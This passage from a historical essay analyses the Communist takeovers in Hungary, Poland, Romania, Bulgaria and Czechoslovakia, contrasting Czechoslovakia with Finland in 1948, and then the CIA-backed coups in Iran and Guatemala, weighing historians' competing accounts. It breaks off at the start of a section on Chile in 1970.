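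The earlier purge of the Smallholders mattered more. Chapin reported that the Communists could veto candidates on the other coalition parties' lists and had encouraged several small opposition parties to keep opposition voters from uniting behind one. Many votes for the Communists' coalition partners therefore went to candidates the Communists had already approved.

Control of the police let the Communists protect the fraud as it happened. In the town of Kisújszállás, Social Democrats caught two lorryloads of people travelling between towns to vote repeatedly, and insisted on their arrest. A political police officer recalled in 1979 that he had telephoned the Soviet town commander for help, taken the prisoners in through the front door of the town hall and let them out at the back. They drove on to the next town and voted again.

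The Left Bloc still won only 203 seats, three short of a majority. In November the authorities annulled all 49 seats of Pfeiffer's new Independence Party, which had received 670,751 votes. The annulment cancelled more than three times as many votes as the highest estimate of the forged slips and raised the Left Bloc's share of the remaining seats to 56 per cent. The Communists absorbed the Social Democrats in June 1948. In the May 1949 election, the only list received 95.6 per cent of the vote (Izsák 2013, *Az első „Népfrontos" választás Magyarországon 1949-ben*).

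### "Salami tactics"

The phrase "salami tactics" is usually traced to Rákosi's lecture of 29 February 1952, which a party journal published in March. He used it to describe how his party forced the Smallholders to expel members, cutting out "in slices" the reactionaries he said were hiding among them. TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, a report on the published lecture, applied the phrase more widely, to "demanding a little more each day". The narrower meaning fits Rákosi's own words better, although he also described a policy of gradual demands, in which the Communists first demanded state control of the banks and later nationalised them. The phrase may be older than the lecture, since Popik's *Salami Tactics* cites a reference book that dates it to the late 1940s.

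Kenez thinks Rákosi was "giving himself too much credit" and that the gradual elimination of the opposition did not follow a carefully prepared plan. Soviet policy changed as relations with the West grew worse, and Moscow allowed, encouraged and finally ordered the Hungarian Communists to go further. In 1945 and 1946 Rákosi had to negotiate seriously with his partners because he did not know how much the Soviet leaders would let him do.

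The lecture also calls for caution because Rákosi was teaching party officials about a victory he had already won, and it suited him to appear to have planned it. The Communists did plan some things, such as which deputies to attack and how many false votes to cast, but this does not show that in 1945 they knew how or when they would take full power.

Rákosi also described the role of Soviet help, which the salami image leaves out. TIME quotes him as saying that Soviet "interferences" were of great value to the party and that with Soviet troops in the country "no open armed revolt was possible". Any Communist leader in 1952 was expected to praise Soviet help, so his remarks are weaker evidence than a reluctant admission would be, but they are consistent with what happened to Kovács.

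### Poland, Romania and Bulgaria

Poland had the strongest armed opposition. Its main non-Communist resistance force, the Home Army, rose against the Germans in Warsaw in August 1944. Kramer notes that Soviet troops waited outside the city for two months while the Germans crushed the uprising, and that Stalin blocked Allied supply flights from Soviet-held bases. Soviet forces then hunted down the surviving Home Army units. Fighting between the underground and the Polish and Soviet security forces went on for years and killed well over ten thousand people. Poland was therefore not a takeover without major fighting, if major fighting means sustained combat between organised forces.

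Alongside this fighting, the Communists used a coalition and rigged ballots against the legal opposition, the Polish People's Party, led by Stanisław Mikołajczyk. In June 1946 they held a referendum whose first question was whether to abolish the upper house of parliament. Mikołajczyk urged a "no" vote to show his party's strength. The official result was about 68 per cent "yes". The true figure, later found in the archives, was about 27 per cent. The authorities learned from the true count that they would probably lose an honest election.

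Before the parliamentary election of January 1947, the police arrested thousands of Mikołajczyk's supporters, and officials disqualified his party's candidate lists in several districts. The official result gave the Communist-led bloc 80.1 per cent and his party 10.3 per cent. The true totals are less certain than those for the referendum. Mikołajczyk fled abroad that October.

The distinctive step in Romania was a Soviet ultimatum to the king. King Michael had overthrown the country's pro-German dictator in August 1944 and changed sides in the war, but Soviet troops occupied the country anyway. In February 1945 Andrey Vyshinsky, who had chosen Latvia's cabinet in 1940, went to Bucharest and gave Michael about two hours to dismiss his prime minister, General Nicolae Rădescu. The Soviet command had moved or disarmed Romanian units in the capital. Michael gave way, and on 6 March he appointed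 Petru Groza, the head of a small left-wing party allied with the Communists, as prime minister.

Groza's government held an election in November 1946 and announced that its bloc had won about 70 per cent of the vote. Historians generally think the opposition National Peasant Party did far better than the official count showed and probably won. Kramer writes that Soviet leaders helped falsify the elections in Romania, Poland and Hungary. The Romanian authorities jailed the National Peasant leader, Iuliu Maniu, in 1947 and forced the king to abdicate that December.

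The Bulgarian Communists came to power at the start of the occupation. The Soviet Union declared war on Bulgaria on 5 September 1944 and its troops crossed the border three days later. On the night of 8 September the Fatherland Front, a coalition in which the Communists were the strongest force, seized Sofia with the help of army units and the war minister. The coup met little resistance, but the new authorities and their supporters then killed thousands of people without trial. By the spring of 1945, special "people's courts" had passed more than 2,700 death sentences on former ministers, deputies, officers and others.

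An opposition survived under Nikola Petkov, an Agrarian leader who had helped found the Fatherland Front and then left the government. It won about a hundred seats in the election of October 1946. Police arrested Petkov inside parliament in June 1947, as the United States was completing its ratification of the peace treaty with Bulgaria. The government hanged him on 23 September despite American and British protests. By then the Western powers had given up most of their formal means of influencing the government.

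### Did Stalin have a plan?

Historians disagree about when Stalin decided on Communist rule in these countries. According to Kenez, conservative historians of Hungary hold that the Red Army's victory in 1945 decided the outcome because Stalin already meant to impose dictatorship wherever his troops stood. Others, including Kenez, believe that by then he had decided only to extend Soviet influence and to allow no hostile state on his borders.

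Stalin told the Yugoslav Communist Milovan Djilas during the war that each power would impose its own social system "as far as his army has power to do so", which supports the first view. Rubicon's *Was there a possibility of a democratic Hungary in 1945* also cites the agreement Churchill and Stalin reached in October 1944, arguing that it gave Soviet forces a free hand in most of the region. But that agreement is better evidence of Stalin's opportunity than of his intentions.

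The Communists badly lost Hungary's free election of 1945, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable for takeover. Kramer argues that Stalin at first wanted a belt of reliably friendly states, which did not all need Communist governments, and that he hardened his policy in late 1946 and early 1947. One reason was the renewed repression inside the Soviet Union, which made him more anxious to keep out Western ideas. Another was the guerrilla war in western Ukraine and the Baltic states. Soviet officials complained that Polish security forces gave them too little help, and Stalin came to think that Communist neighbours would be more useful.

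Kramer disputes the claim in some accounts that the Marshall Plan caused this change. He dates Soviet planning for the Cominform, the body that tied the European Communist parties to Moscow, to early 1946 or before, more than a year before the plan was announced. Kenez puts more weight on the growing Cold War and on the removal of Communists from the French and Italian governments in 1947. Once Stalin lost hope of influencing Western Europe from within, he had less reason to care how people there saw his conduct in Hungary.

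Some of the evidence fits either view. In 1946 Stalin told Polish Communists that there was "no need to rush" and that they should use parliament and other institutions to isolate their enemies. He may have been advising them to carry out a settled plan slowly, or he may not yet have decided how far to go. The early seizure of the police also fits either view, because Stalin would have wanted control of the police even if he wanted only obedient neighbours.

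The argument that Stalin's policy hardened later is stronger for Hungary than for Bulgaria and Romania. Kramer himself calls the Bulgarian and Romanian coalitions "mostly cosmetic" and says that the Communists began eliminating opponents as soon as the governments were in place. Stalin probably intended to control all four countries from the start, and decided how and how quickly to do it as he went along.

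The Communists depended on Soviet force. Kramer judges that without direct or implicit Soviet military backing, the region's Communists could have taken power only in Albania, Yugoslavia and perhaps eventually Czechoslovakia. Finland's Communists also joined a coalition after the war, and one of them ran the interior ministry from 1945 to 1948, but the Red Army had not occupied the country. They lost the ministry and then an election in 1948, and went into opposition. The comparison is only partial because, according to Kramer, Soviet leaders considered helping to set up a Communist regime in Finland and decided against it.

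## The Communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia, February 1948

Of the Communist takeovers, Czechoslovakia's has the strongest claim to have come from within, because no Soviet troops were in the country at the time. In November 1945 President Truman proposed to Stalin that American and Soviet forces leave together by 1 December, and Stalin agreed. Steil (2018), in *Why Czechoslovakia Fell to Communism*, points out that the deal favoured the Soviet Union, which kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers near the border. But the Czechoslovak Communists had no Soviet garrison to arrest their opponents, as Soviet soldiers had arrested Béla Kovács in Budapest.

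### The Communists' strength before the crisis

In the election of May 1946 the Communists won 38 per cent of the vote, with 40 per cent in the Czech lands and 30 per cent in Slovakia. The voting was free, but only parties in the governing coalition, the National Front, could stand. The coalition had banned the Agrarians, the largest party before the war. The Communist leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister of a cabinet of 26, nine of them Communists. His party ran the interior, information and agriculture ministries, among others. The defence minister, General Ludvík Svoboda, belonged to no party but sympathised with the Communists. Communist Party membership grew from about 40,000 in 1945 to 1.35 million in 1948, more than a tenth of the population.

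Much of this support was genuine. Many Czechs had lost faith in Britain and France at Munich in 1938, when both agreed to give Czechoslovakia's border regions to Hitler, and the Red Army had entered Prague as a liberator in 1945. *New Research on February 1948 in Czechoslovakia* (Myant, 2008) describes a broad move to the left in which all the legal parties accepted the Soviet alliance and the nationalisation of most industry. In Radio Prague International's *Communist coup confirmed Czechoslovak reality but was wake-up call for West*, the historian Igor Lukeš says people also joined the party to get better flats, better jobs or property that expelled Germans had left behind.

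The Communists were strong in the police. They told Soviet leaders that party members made up more than half of the uniformed force. Their hold on the army is disputed. Lukeš says it was complete by 1947, but Kudrna (2024), in *Pozapomenutý dokument poodhaluje pozadí smrti Jana Masaryka*, dates it to the purges after the coup. Myant's account supports Kudrna. The party claimed a third of the generals as supporters, but most of these were specialists who commanded no troops.

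### Stalin and the Marshall Plan

On 4 July 1947, before Moscow had settled its position, the Czechoslovak government decided to attend the Paris conference on the Marshall Plan. The Soviet party first sent Gottwald a telegram recommending attendance, then another on 8 July opposing it. The next day Stalin received Gottwald, Foreign Minister Jan Masaryk and Justice Minister Prokop Drtina.

The minutes in Kaplan and Mastný's *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan* show how little Stalin needed to threaten. He said that Czechoslovakia's friendship with the Soviet Union depended on the matter, and that going to Paris would be "a break in the front". The ministers replied that 60 to 80 per cent of their trade was with the West. Masaryk asked whether a delegation might go one day and leave the next. Stalin refused even that and suggested wording for the withdrawal. He also offered 200,000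 tonnes of wheat. The government withdrew on 10 July after a long argument.

The Soviet Union forced this reversal without having troops stationed in Czechoslovakia. A cabinet with a non-Communist majority reversed a unanimous decision within a day because it thought it could not risk losing its only protector against Germany. The United States then made Czechoslovakia more dependent on the Soviet Union. According to Steil, Trade Minister Hubert Ripka had asked the Americans for 200,000 to 300,000 tons of wheat and got only conditions, while Stalin promised the grain at once. Ripka, an opponent of the Communists, complained that "these idiots in Washington have driven us straight into the Stalinist camp".

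In September 1947 the Soviet Union founded the Cominform, and Gottwald came under attack for "parliamentary illusions", meaning too much trust in elections. He still treated the election due in May 1948 as the main contest and hoped to win 51 per cent of the vote.

Many accounts say the Communists staged the coup because they expected to lose that election. Myant's evidence contradicts Connelly's claim in *The Failures of Czech Democracy, 1918–1948* (2024) that polls predicted a landslide for their opponents. Pollsters surveyed voters in January 1948, but nobody counted the returns until 1968, and they suggested only small changes since 1946. President Edvard Beneš told the British ambassador on 10 February that he expected the Communists to lose a little ground. A false belief could still have influenced events, because leaders of the National Socialists, a Czech centre-left party with no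 connection to the Nazis, expected large Communist losses, and the Soviet embassy reported such hopes to Moscow. But Gottwald apparently thought he could keep governing without a majority.

### Eight police commanders and twelve resignations

On 13 February 1948 the cabinet voted to make the interior minister, Václav Nosek, cancel the dismissal of eight police commanders in Prague. None of the eight was a Communist, and their replacements were loyal to the Communist Party. The National Socialists had particular reason to object to the dismissals, because an inquiry under Drtina, a member of their party, had found that security officials had fabricated spying charges against National Socialists in the town of Most. The Communists were also planning to station police at every election meeting, with power to act against speakers who made "anti-state" remarks.

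Nosek did not carry out the cabinet's decision. On 17 February the ministers of the National Socialist Party, the Catholic People's Party and the Slovak Democratic Party agreed to resign if he kept stalling (Kamiński 1994, *The Attitude of Great Britain and the United States*). All twelve ministers resigned on 20 February, though some accounts say 21 February. They hoped Beneš would either refuse their resignations, which would put pressure on Gottwald to give way, or call an early election.

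The ministers who resigned had miscounted. A government could stay in office as long as half of its members remained, not counting the prime minister. Thirteen ministers remained besides Gottwald: eight Communists, three Social Democrats, Masaryk and Svoboda. If one more had resigned, the government would have fallen. Instead, Gottwald could claim to lead a lawful government with twelve vacancies and ask Beneš to let him fill them.

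Gottwald had not expected the resignations and took a few hours to work out his response. Steil quotes his later recollection: "I prayed that this stupidity over the resignations would go on".

### The five days

On Saturday 21 February Gottwald addressed a huge crowd in Prague and called for "action committees", groups of Communists and their allies who would purge opponents from public life. Over the next few days the committees took over ministries, factories and the offices of rival parties, and kept some of the resigning ministers out of their buildings. A congress of works councils that the Communists had planned weeks earlier met on Sunday 22 February and backed Gottwald almost unanimously.

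Arrests increased after the congress, and police detained several hundred opponents over the following days. The party also created a workers' militia. Myant describes it as small and poorly armed, with some units parading without weapons and no help from the army, although later images of armed workers suggest a decisive force. On Monday 23 February Svoboda declared that the army stood "beside the USSR and its other allies", and he kept the troops in barracks. The same day, the interior ministry occupied the offices of non-Communist newspapers.

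On Tuesday millions of workers joined a one-hour general strike. The Social Democrats, who had so far tried to stay neutral, also gave way. Supporters of their pro-Communist wing, led by Zdeněk Fierlinger, seized the party's headquarters that morning, and Fierlinger threatened to found a separate party. Visitors from the Polish Socialist Party had also been pressing the Social Democratic leaders to accept the Communists' terms. That night the party's chairman agreed to join Gottwald's new government.

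Beneš accepted the resignations and signed the list of new ministers on 25 February. The new cabinet was nominally a coalition, but Gottwald had chosen the ministers from the other parties for their willingness to cooperate. Police beat students who marched to the castle in support of the president. *Cabinet memorandum by Foreign Secretary, E. Bevin* (1948) cites a British embassy report that five students had died, but Myant's survey of the research mentions no deaths among them. Masaryk stayed on as foreign minister until 10 March, when he was found dead below his window. Investigators have never settled whether he killed himself, but Beneš had already yielded before Masaryk died.

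During the crisis, Beneš's office received 5,237 telegrams and resolutions supporting the Communist position and 150 opposing it. The ratio shows which side was trying to mobilise people, but it is a poor measure of public opinion because the Communists organised the campaign and, according to Steil, activists locked out or beat workers who refused to attend rallies.

### Decisions that could have gone otherwise

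A thirteenth minister could plausibly have resigned. Václav Majer, the Social Democratic minister of supplies, wanted his party to support the other democrats, and Masaryk belonged to no party that could stop him from resigning. Kudrna says that the resigning ministers had discussed the plan with Masaryk beforehand. If so, they misjudged him badly, since he was furious and called them "fools, idiots". Even their own members of parliament had not known about the resignations in advance. But a thirteenth resignation would not have settled the crisis, because the Communists would have kept control of the police and the crowds, and Beneš would still have had to decide who formed the next government.

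The ministers could also have stayed in the cabinet, where they had a majority on the police question. Lukeš defends their decision to leave, arguing that by staying they would have shared responsibility for the destruction of Czech democracy. But staying in office had worked for the Slovak Democrats in the autumn of 1947, when the Communists tried to drive them out of Slovakia's regional government with something close to Hungary's salami tactics. The Czech non-Communist parties supported the Slovak Democrats, who were weakened but remained in office.

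After resigning, the ministers did little to win the confrontation. Some went to their holiday homes for the weekend. The British ambassador, Pierson Dixon, thought they had lost the initiative in those two days, before the Communists had fully mobilised. The ministers' political record probably explains their inactivity better than poor planning does. They had supported the Soviet alliance and most of the economic programme for three years, so they had no ready way to explain to the public why the Communists were now a danger.

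The most important decision was Beneš's. Despite the demonstrations, new ministers still needed his appointment, so he could have refused to fill the vacancies and waited, as the National Socialists hoped. He was also commander-in-chief of an army that the Communists did not fully control. Jan Šrámek, the leader of the People's Party, had warned the other ministers that Beneš might not support them, but he resigned with them anyway. Steil writes that Beneš agreed on 18 February to back new elections, whereas Myant thinks Beneš probably did not know about the resignations in advance. Both could be right if the ministers complained to him about the police without telling him they planned to resign.

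Beneš may have given in for several reasons. Lukeš stresses his poor health. Beneš had suffered at least one small stroke and sometimes could not read, and in December 1947 the previous British ambassador had warned that a series of shocks might leave him "a completely broken man". Lukeš also thinks Beneš could not imagine a dramatic act of defiance and accepted in 1948, as in 1938, what he took to be inevitable. Beneš may also have feared civil war or a Soviet invasion. Myant finds it unclear whether the arrests influenced him at all.

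Western governments gave Beneš no reason to hold out. The American ambassador, Laurence Steinhardt, was away from Prague from late November until the day of the resignations. On 24 February Dixon proposed a personal message of encouragement from the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. The next morning Bevin allowed Dixon to convey sympathy orally, but Beneš signed the list before Dixon could do so. The American secretary of state, George Marshall, thought a Communist government would merely "crystallize and confirm" a foreign policy that already followed Moscow's. A message alone probably would not have changed Beneš's mind, and after Munich he had little reason to expect anything more.

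### Zorin's mission

The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, arrived in Prague on 19 February, supposedly to check on grain deliveries. Historians give two incompatible accounts of what he told Gottwald about the Soviet army.

In the older version, which Kamiński repeats, Zorin brought an offer of military help from Stalin, and Gottwald declined because he thought his party could win by itself. Kamiński's source is a 1985 book by Karel Kaplan, a Czech historian then in exile. The newer version is based on evidence from Zorin's telegrams to and from Moscow, published in the 1990s by the Russian historian Galina Murashko. In *Tajemství se sedmi pečetěmi?*, Prečan concludes from the telegrams that Gottwald and Rudolf Slánský, the party's general secretary, wanted the Soviet army to make a show of force at the border, and that the Soviet leadership considered this inappropriate.

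The telegrams are the better evidence because officials wrote them to each other during the crisis. They record Moscow's refusal directly, but Gottwald's request only as Zorin reported it, and Zorin was also complaining that Gottwald avoided tough measures. Murashko worked from an incomplete set of the telegrams. Myant adds that nobody has shown that Zorin ruled out armed intervention in all circumstances.

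In both versions, Zorin wanted Gottwald to be tougher. According to Steil, Zorin told him to "be firmer" and to prepare to breach the constitution and the laws if necessary. This may help explain why arrests increased after 22 February. The party leaders had met on 19 February without agreeing on a plan, and Gottwald and Slánský had advised patience. Kamiński dates their decision to attack to the talk with Zorin. But Gottwald's main method, asking the president to fill twelve vacancies, became possible only when the ministers resigned, which they had agreed to do two days before Zorin landed.

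British officials suspected Soviet direction from the start but could not prove it. The UK delegation to the United Nations (1948) argued in a telegram of 18 March that Communist parties took their orders from Moscow and the Cominform coordinated them. The delegation inferred this from how Communist parties usually worked and had no evidence about what had happened in Prague. Three weeks earlier, Bevin had decided against protesting to the Soviet government because he had no evidence that it had intervened.

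A later Soviet document suggests that Moscow did not consider the coup its own plan. Baroch (2008), in *February 1948*, reports that the historian Jiří Pernes found in a Moscow archive an analysis of the Czechoslovak party's mistakes, written for Mikhail Suslov, a senior Soviet official. Soviet analysts criticised the party for believing in a peaceful transition without sacrifices, overrating parliament and relying on the May election, which they would hardly have done if it had been carrying out Moscow's instructions. They may have exaggerated, because a nearly bloodless victory fitted poorly with the Stalinist doctrine that class struggle had to grow sharper. Still, Stalin sent Gottwald no praise until September 1948.

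Gottwald gave his own explanation to his central committee that November, in a speech that Kudrna has published. He told comrades who thought the party should have taken power in 1945 that it had been too weak then and its opponents not yet isolated. He also said that when a left-wing general strike failed in December 1920, the Soviet Union was fighting to survive and could not support Czech workers, but that by 1948 the international balance was completely different. Like Rákosi's praise of Soviet help, this remark is weak evidence.

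Zorin's visit was probably not decisive, because Gottwald already had the police, the crowds and a legal opening. Beneš would probably have given way to these even if Zorin had stayed in Moscow. The Soviet pressure of the previous summer is more likely to have been decisive. Kaplan argues that the coalition worked reasonably well until mid-1947 and broke down after Moscow changed its view of Europe. Without that change, Gottwald might have kept sharing power at least until the May election.

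The effect of the Soviet army is harder to judge. It did not move, and Moscow refused even a show of force at the border. But Gottwald reminded Beneš, who did not know of Moscow's refusal, that there was always the Soviet Union. If fear of invasion kept Beneš from using the Czechoslovak army or from waiting, Soviet force contributed to the outcome without being used. No direct record of his reasoning shows whether it did. His illness and his opponents' control of the streets might have been enough to make him give in.

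### Finland in the same spring

On 22 February, in the middle of the Prague crisis, Stalin wrote to the Finnish president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, to propose a treaty of mutual assistance like those the Soviet Union had just made with Hungary and Romania. Finland's interior minister, Yrjö Leino, was a Communist, and Communists had great influence in the state police. In March, Hertta Kuusinen, a leading Finnish Communist, said publicly that Czechoslovakia's road was Finland's road too.

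Finland did not follow Czechoslovakia. Its negotiators obtained a narrower treaty, signed on 6 April, which obliged Finland to fight only if Germany or a German ally attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Leino himself warned the army's commander that there might be unrest, and the authorities put troops and police on alert in April. In May parliament passed a vote of no confidence in Leino for handing over 19 people to the Soviet Union in 1945, and Paasikivi dismissed him. The Communist-led alliance called strikes but settled for a compromise. In the July election it fell from 49 of the 200 seats to 38, and the next government left it out.

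| | Czechoslovakia | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Communist vote in the first post-war election | 38% | 23.5% (Communist-led alliance) |
| Prime minister in February 1948 | Communist | From the Communist-led alliance |
| Interior minister | Communist | Communist |
| Soviet troops in the country | None | Naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki |
| Social Democrats | Split, then joined the Communists | Mostly opposed the Communists |
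| Army | Stayed in barracks | On alert to defend the government |
| President | Accepted Gottwald's list | Dismissed the interior minister |

Lukeš argues that geography did not doom Czechoslovakia, because Finland avoided a Communist takeover even though it was closer to the centre of Soviet power and Russia had once ruled it. The comparison supports him. It also shows that Communist control of the interior ministry was not enough on its own to bring about a takeover, since a Communist had run that ministry in Finland too. The presence of Soviet troops does not explain the different outcomes either, because they were stationed in Finland but not in Czechoslovakia.

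Stalin's wish for friendly neighbours does not explain the difference between Finland and Czechoslovakia either. Both countries signed treaties with the Soviet Union and stayed out of the Marshall Plan, Czechoslovakia before Finland, but only Czechoslovakia lost its democracy. Stalin may have been less willing to tolerate an independent government in Czechoslovakia because it bordered the American zone of Germany.

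The remaining differences are the size of the Communist vote, the Social Democrats' position, the army's readiness and the president's conduct. Two countries are too few to separate their effects. It is also uncertain whether Finland defeated a coup, because historians have found no firm evidence that the Finnish Communists had planned one. Kramer found that Soviet leaders considered a Communist regime in Finland and decided against it, which suggests restraint in Moscow. But Finnish resistance may have caused some of that restraint, since Stalin had learned from the war of 1939–40 what losses an occupation might bring.

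The Finns also had the example of Prague to learn from. The Czechs had received their own warning in January 1948, when the British Foreign Office sent its embassy in Prague papers for the Czech National Socialist Party on how Communists had rigged elections in Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. The papers prepared the Czechs for fraud in the May election, but Gottwald took power in February.

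## American covert action in Iran, Guatemala and Chile

In Prague the army stayed in its barracks while Gottwald took power, but in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, the army overthrew or abandoned the government after the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly worked to bring it down. The CIA's operations resembled the covert political warfare Kennan had proposed in 1948. They are among the dozens of American attempts at covert regime change during the Cold War that the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke has counted.

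### Iran: the oil dispute and the plan

In March 1951 Iran's parliament, the Majlis, voted to nationalise the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held half the stock. Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had proposed the law, became prime minister at the end of April. According to *Zendebad, Shah!* (Koch, 1998), an internal CIA history that the agency released in 2017, Britain responded by stopping shipments of steel, sugar and oil equipment to Iran and sending a cruiser and four destroyers to exercise near the oil port of Abadan. Iranian oil gradually stopped reaching the world market. The company had supplied nearly a quarter of the Iranian treasury's receipts, and Mosaddegh now had to put 20,000 of its former workers on the government payroll.

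The warships did not intimidate Mosaddegh. In July 1952 he resigned in a dispute with the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, over who should appoint the war minister. Mosaddegh's coalition, the National Front, controlled the streets for five days. Sixty-nine people died, but the Shah would not use the army, and he gave in and reappointed Mosaddegh. Over the next year much of the National Front deserted Mosaddegh, including the cleric Abol-Qasem Kashani. In August 1953 Mosaddegh dissolved the Majlis after a referendum in which "yes" and "no" voters had to use separate polling places.

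British officials wanted to overthrow Mosaddegh but needed American help, which they got only after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. The Americans' main justification was fear of Iran's Communist party, the Tudeh. But Brew points out in *The 1953 Coup D'Etat in Iran* that American intelligence had estimated in November 1952 that a Tudeh takeover was unlikely before the end of 1953. The CIA and others pressed for a gloomier estimate, which appeared in January 1953. Historians still disagree about why Washington chose covert action when it did, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019).

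Under the plan, code-named TPAJAX, the Shah would sign decrees dismissing Mosaddegh and appointing General Fazlollah Zahedi in his place, and friendly officers would enforce them. The Shah hesitated for weeks. His twin sister flew in from Europe to persuade him and failed. He signed on 13 August.

### Failure on 15–16 August, success on the 19th

Just before midnight on 15 August, Colonel Nematollah Nassiri took two truckloads of soldiers to Mosaddegh's house to deliver the decree and arrest him. Troops loyal to Mosaddegh arrested Nassiri instead. The general who was supposed to seize army headquarters saw soldiers around the building and turned back. The Shah flew to Baghdad and then to Rome. On 17 August CIA analysts, who did not know how deeply their agency was involved, wrote that the failure had broken the opposition's will.

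Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer running the operation in Tehran, did not give up. With Zahedi in hiding, Roosevelt set out to publicise the decrees so that Iranians would see Mosaddegh as the one defying the law. Meanwhile, Tudeh demonstrators were pulling down the Shah's statues, which alarmed people who had no strong feelings about Mosaddegh.

On the morning of 19 August a crowd formed in the poor districts of south Tehran behind weightlifters, wrestlers and acrobats from traditional exercise clubs. Koch thinks the Rashidian brothers, who worked for British intelligence, almost certainly brought the athletes out. Clerics had been warning the poor of a Communist takeover. Security forces watched the crowd wreck the offices of a pro-Mosaddegh newspaper, and by 11:30 truckloads of soldiers were driving through the city in support of the Shah. That afternoon royalists captured the radio station.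 Troops fought around Mosaddegh's house until he escaped over the wall.

Newspapers at the time reported about 300 deaths that day, and the lowest later estimates are around 200. The new government later executed Mosaddegh's foreign minister, Hossein Fatemi, and more than two dozen officers who belonged to a secret Tudeh network in the army.

### Who overthrew Mosaddegh?

*The Iran Coup That Never Dies* (2021) calls the American role minor and mainly credits Iranian generals, clerics and ordinary citizens. *The United States Overthrew Iran's Last Democratic Leader* (Alvandi, 2019) argues that archival records show the American government, not the clergy, was the key actor. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Remembering and Learning From U.S. Responsibility for the 1953 Coup*, Alvandi and the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski describe the activist clerics Kashani and Behbahani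 as mavericks whom the mainstream clergy often disdained. This is a good reason not to say that "the clergy" removed Mosaddegh, but a weaker reason to think the two men were unimportant, since mavericks can also raise a crowd.

The official documents have not settled the argument. The U.S. State Department published a volume on Iran in 1989 that left out the CIA's part in the coup, and in 2017 it published another to fill the gaps. According to Byrne (2017), in *History Meets Politics*, the new volume still lacks most records of the operation, the CIA's three internal histories, the British files and any record of Eisenhower's approval. CIA staff had destroyed most of the operational files in 1962 to free filing space. Brew concludes that the new volume adds little about the events of August, beyond confirming that the CIA and its agents worked with Iranians.

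In a cable in the volume dated 18 August, the day before the government fell, CIA headquarters told its Tehran station that operations against Mosaddegh should stop unless Roosevelt and the American ambassador strongly advised otherwise. Washington had nearly given up, which fits the view that Iranians brought the government down, but Roosevelt had not stopped his operations.

Koch takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that the CIA only helped start the demonstrations, which grew in a way that surprised even Roosevelt. He also accepts that Roosevelt had neither the money nor the agents to produce the royalist demonstrations in distant cities. These admissions are credible because they reduce the achievement of his own employer, the CIA. But Koch argues that the Iranian plotters would have done nothing without Roosevelt, since they went into hiding as soon as Nassiri was arrested.

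The argument about the crowd also tends to leave out how the crisis began. Iranians came out on 19 August because the Shah had dismissed Mosaddegh as prime minister and then fled. The Shah had signed the dismissal as part of a British and American plan, and he fled because the plan had failed. Mosaddegh had lost so many allies that he might well have fallen later, but probably not that week. Outside action was therefore decisive. The split in the National Front helped make its success possible, and so did the loss of oil income, which Britain had caused.

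The army completed the coup after crowds took control of the streets on 19 August. Koch writes that the army had a long tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets before acting. The new rulers still did not trust the capital's garrison and ordered in battalions from four distant cities.

### Guatemala: a small invasion and a large threat

Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, was a colonel who had won election in 1950. His land reform of 1952 took uncultivated land from large estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company. Communists advised him and held four seats in the Guatemalan Congress. CIA officials had been planning his removal since 1952, and in August 1953, the month Mosaddegh fell, Eisenhower approved an operation code-named PBSUCCESS.

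The CIA gave an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, about 480 men, a radio station and roughly a dozen aircraft. From 1 May 1954 the station, which claimed to be broadcasting from inside Guatemala, reported a growing rebel movement that barely existed. The United States also isolated Guatemala diplomatically, persuading the American states in March to condemn, by 17 votes to one, Communist control of any government in the hemisphere. It had refused for years to sell Guatemala weapons, and when a shipload of Czechoslovak arms arrived in May, the US Navy began stopping and searching ships bound for Guatemala.

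Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras on 18 June. The invasion went badly as a military campaign. At Gualán, some 30 soldiers under a junior officer held off a rebel column four times as large, and at Puerto Barrios, policemen and armed dock workers drove off another. The aircraft did little damage, though they frightened people in the capital. Árbenz grounded his own air force after a pilot defected, fearing others would follow.

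Árbenz had let the rebels advance so that nobody could accuse Guatemala of attacking Honduras, and sent his best troops to stop them at Zacapa. The troops did not fight. Árbenz sent an officer to find out why, and the commanders sent back word that they believed the Americans were threatening Guatemala because of Árbenz and his Communist friends, and that they would march on the capital if he did not resign. He ordered the army to arm civilians, but it refused, and he resigned on 27 June.

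The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed many of the participants, argues that the officers feared an American invasion far more than they feared Castillo Armas. The fighting supports this view, since an army of more than 5,000 had no military reason to surrender to a few hundred men whom policemen could beat. Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, who took over from Árbenz, promised to outlaw the Communists but also to go on fighting Castillo Armas, which also suggests that the army wanted to appease the United States and was not frightened of the rebels. The American ambassador, John Peurifoy, rejected Díaz, a CIA aircraft bombed a base in the capital, and other officers removed Díaz within days. By early July, Castillo Armas was leading the government.

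The officers also had other motives. Many disliked the Communists' influence and the idea of armed peasants, and having abandoned their president, they may have preferred to say later that they were saving the country from invasion. But they had lived with the land reform for two years without overthrowing him. In June 1954 they had new evidence of how far the United States would go, and the rebels mattered mainly as part of that evidence. In Schelling's terms, the operation was compellence aimed at the officer corps.

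*Secret History* (Cullather 2006), written inside the CIA from its own files, describes how the 1954 operation in Guatemala rested on misread intelligence and how officials proclaimed it a success even as its mistakes were becoming clear. When Eisenhower asked how many men Castillo Armas had lost, a CIA officer told him one, though dozens had died. The new government then jailed thousands of people and killed perhaps several hundred. A UN-backed truth commission found that about 200,000 people died or disappeared in the civil war of 1960–96, which had many causes besides the events of 1954.

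Outside pressure was more clearly decisive in Guatemala than in Iran. Koch notes that Árbenz controlled a comparatively stable government, whereas Mosaddegh "presided over a shambles".

### Chile: the failed attempt of 1970

In Chile, the United States tried hardest to organise a coup in 1970, and it failed. On 4 September that year Salvador Allende, a Marxist leading a left-wing coalition, came first in the presidential election with just over 36 per cent of the vote, so Congress had to choose between the top two candidates on 24 October.

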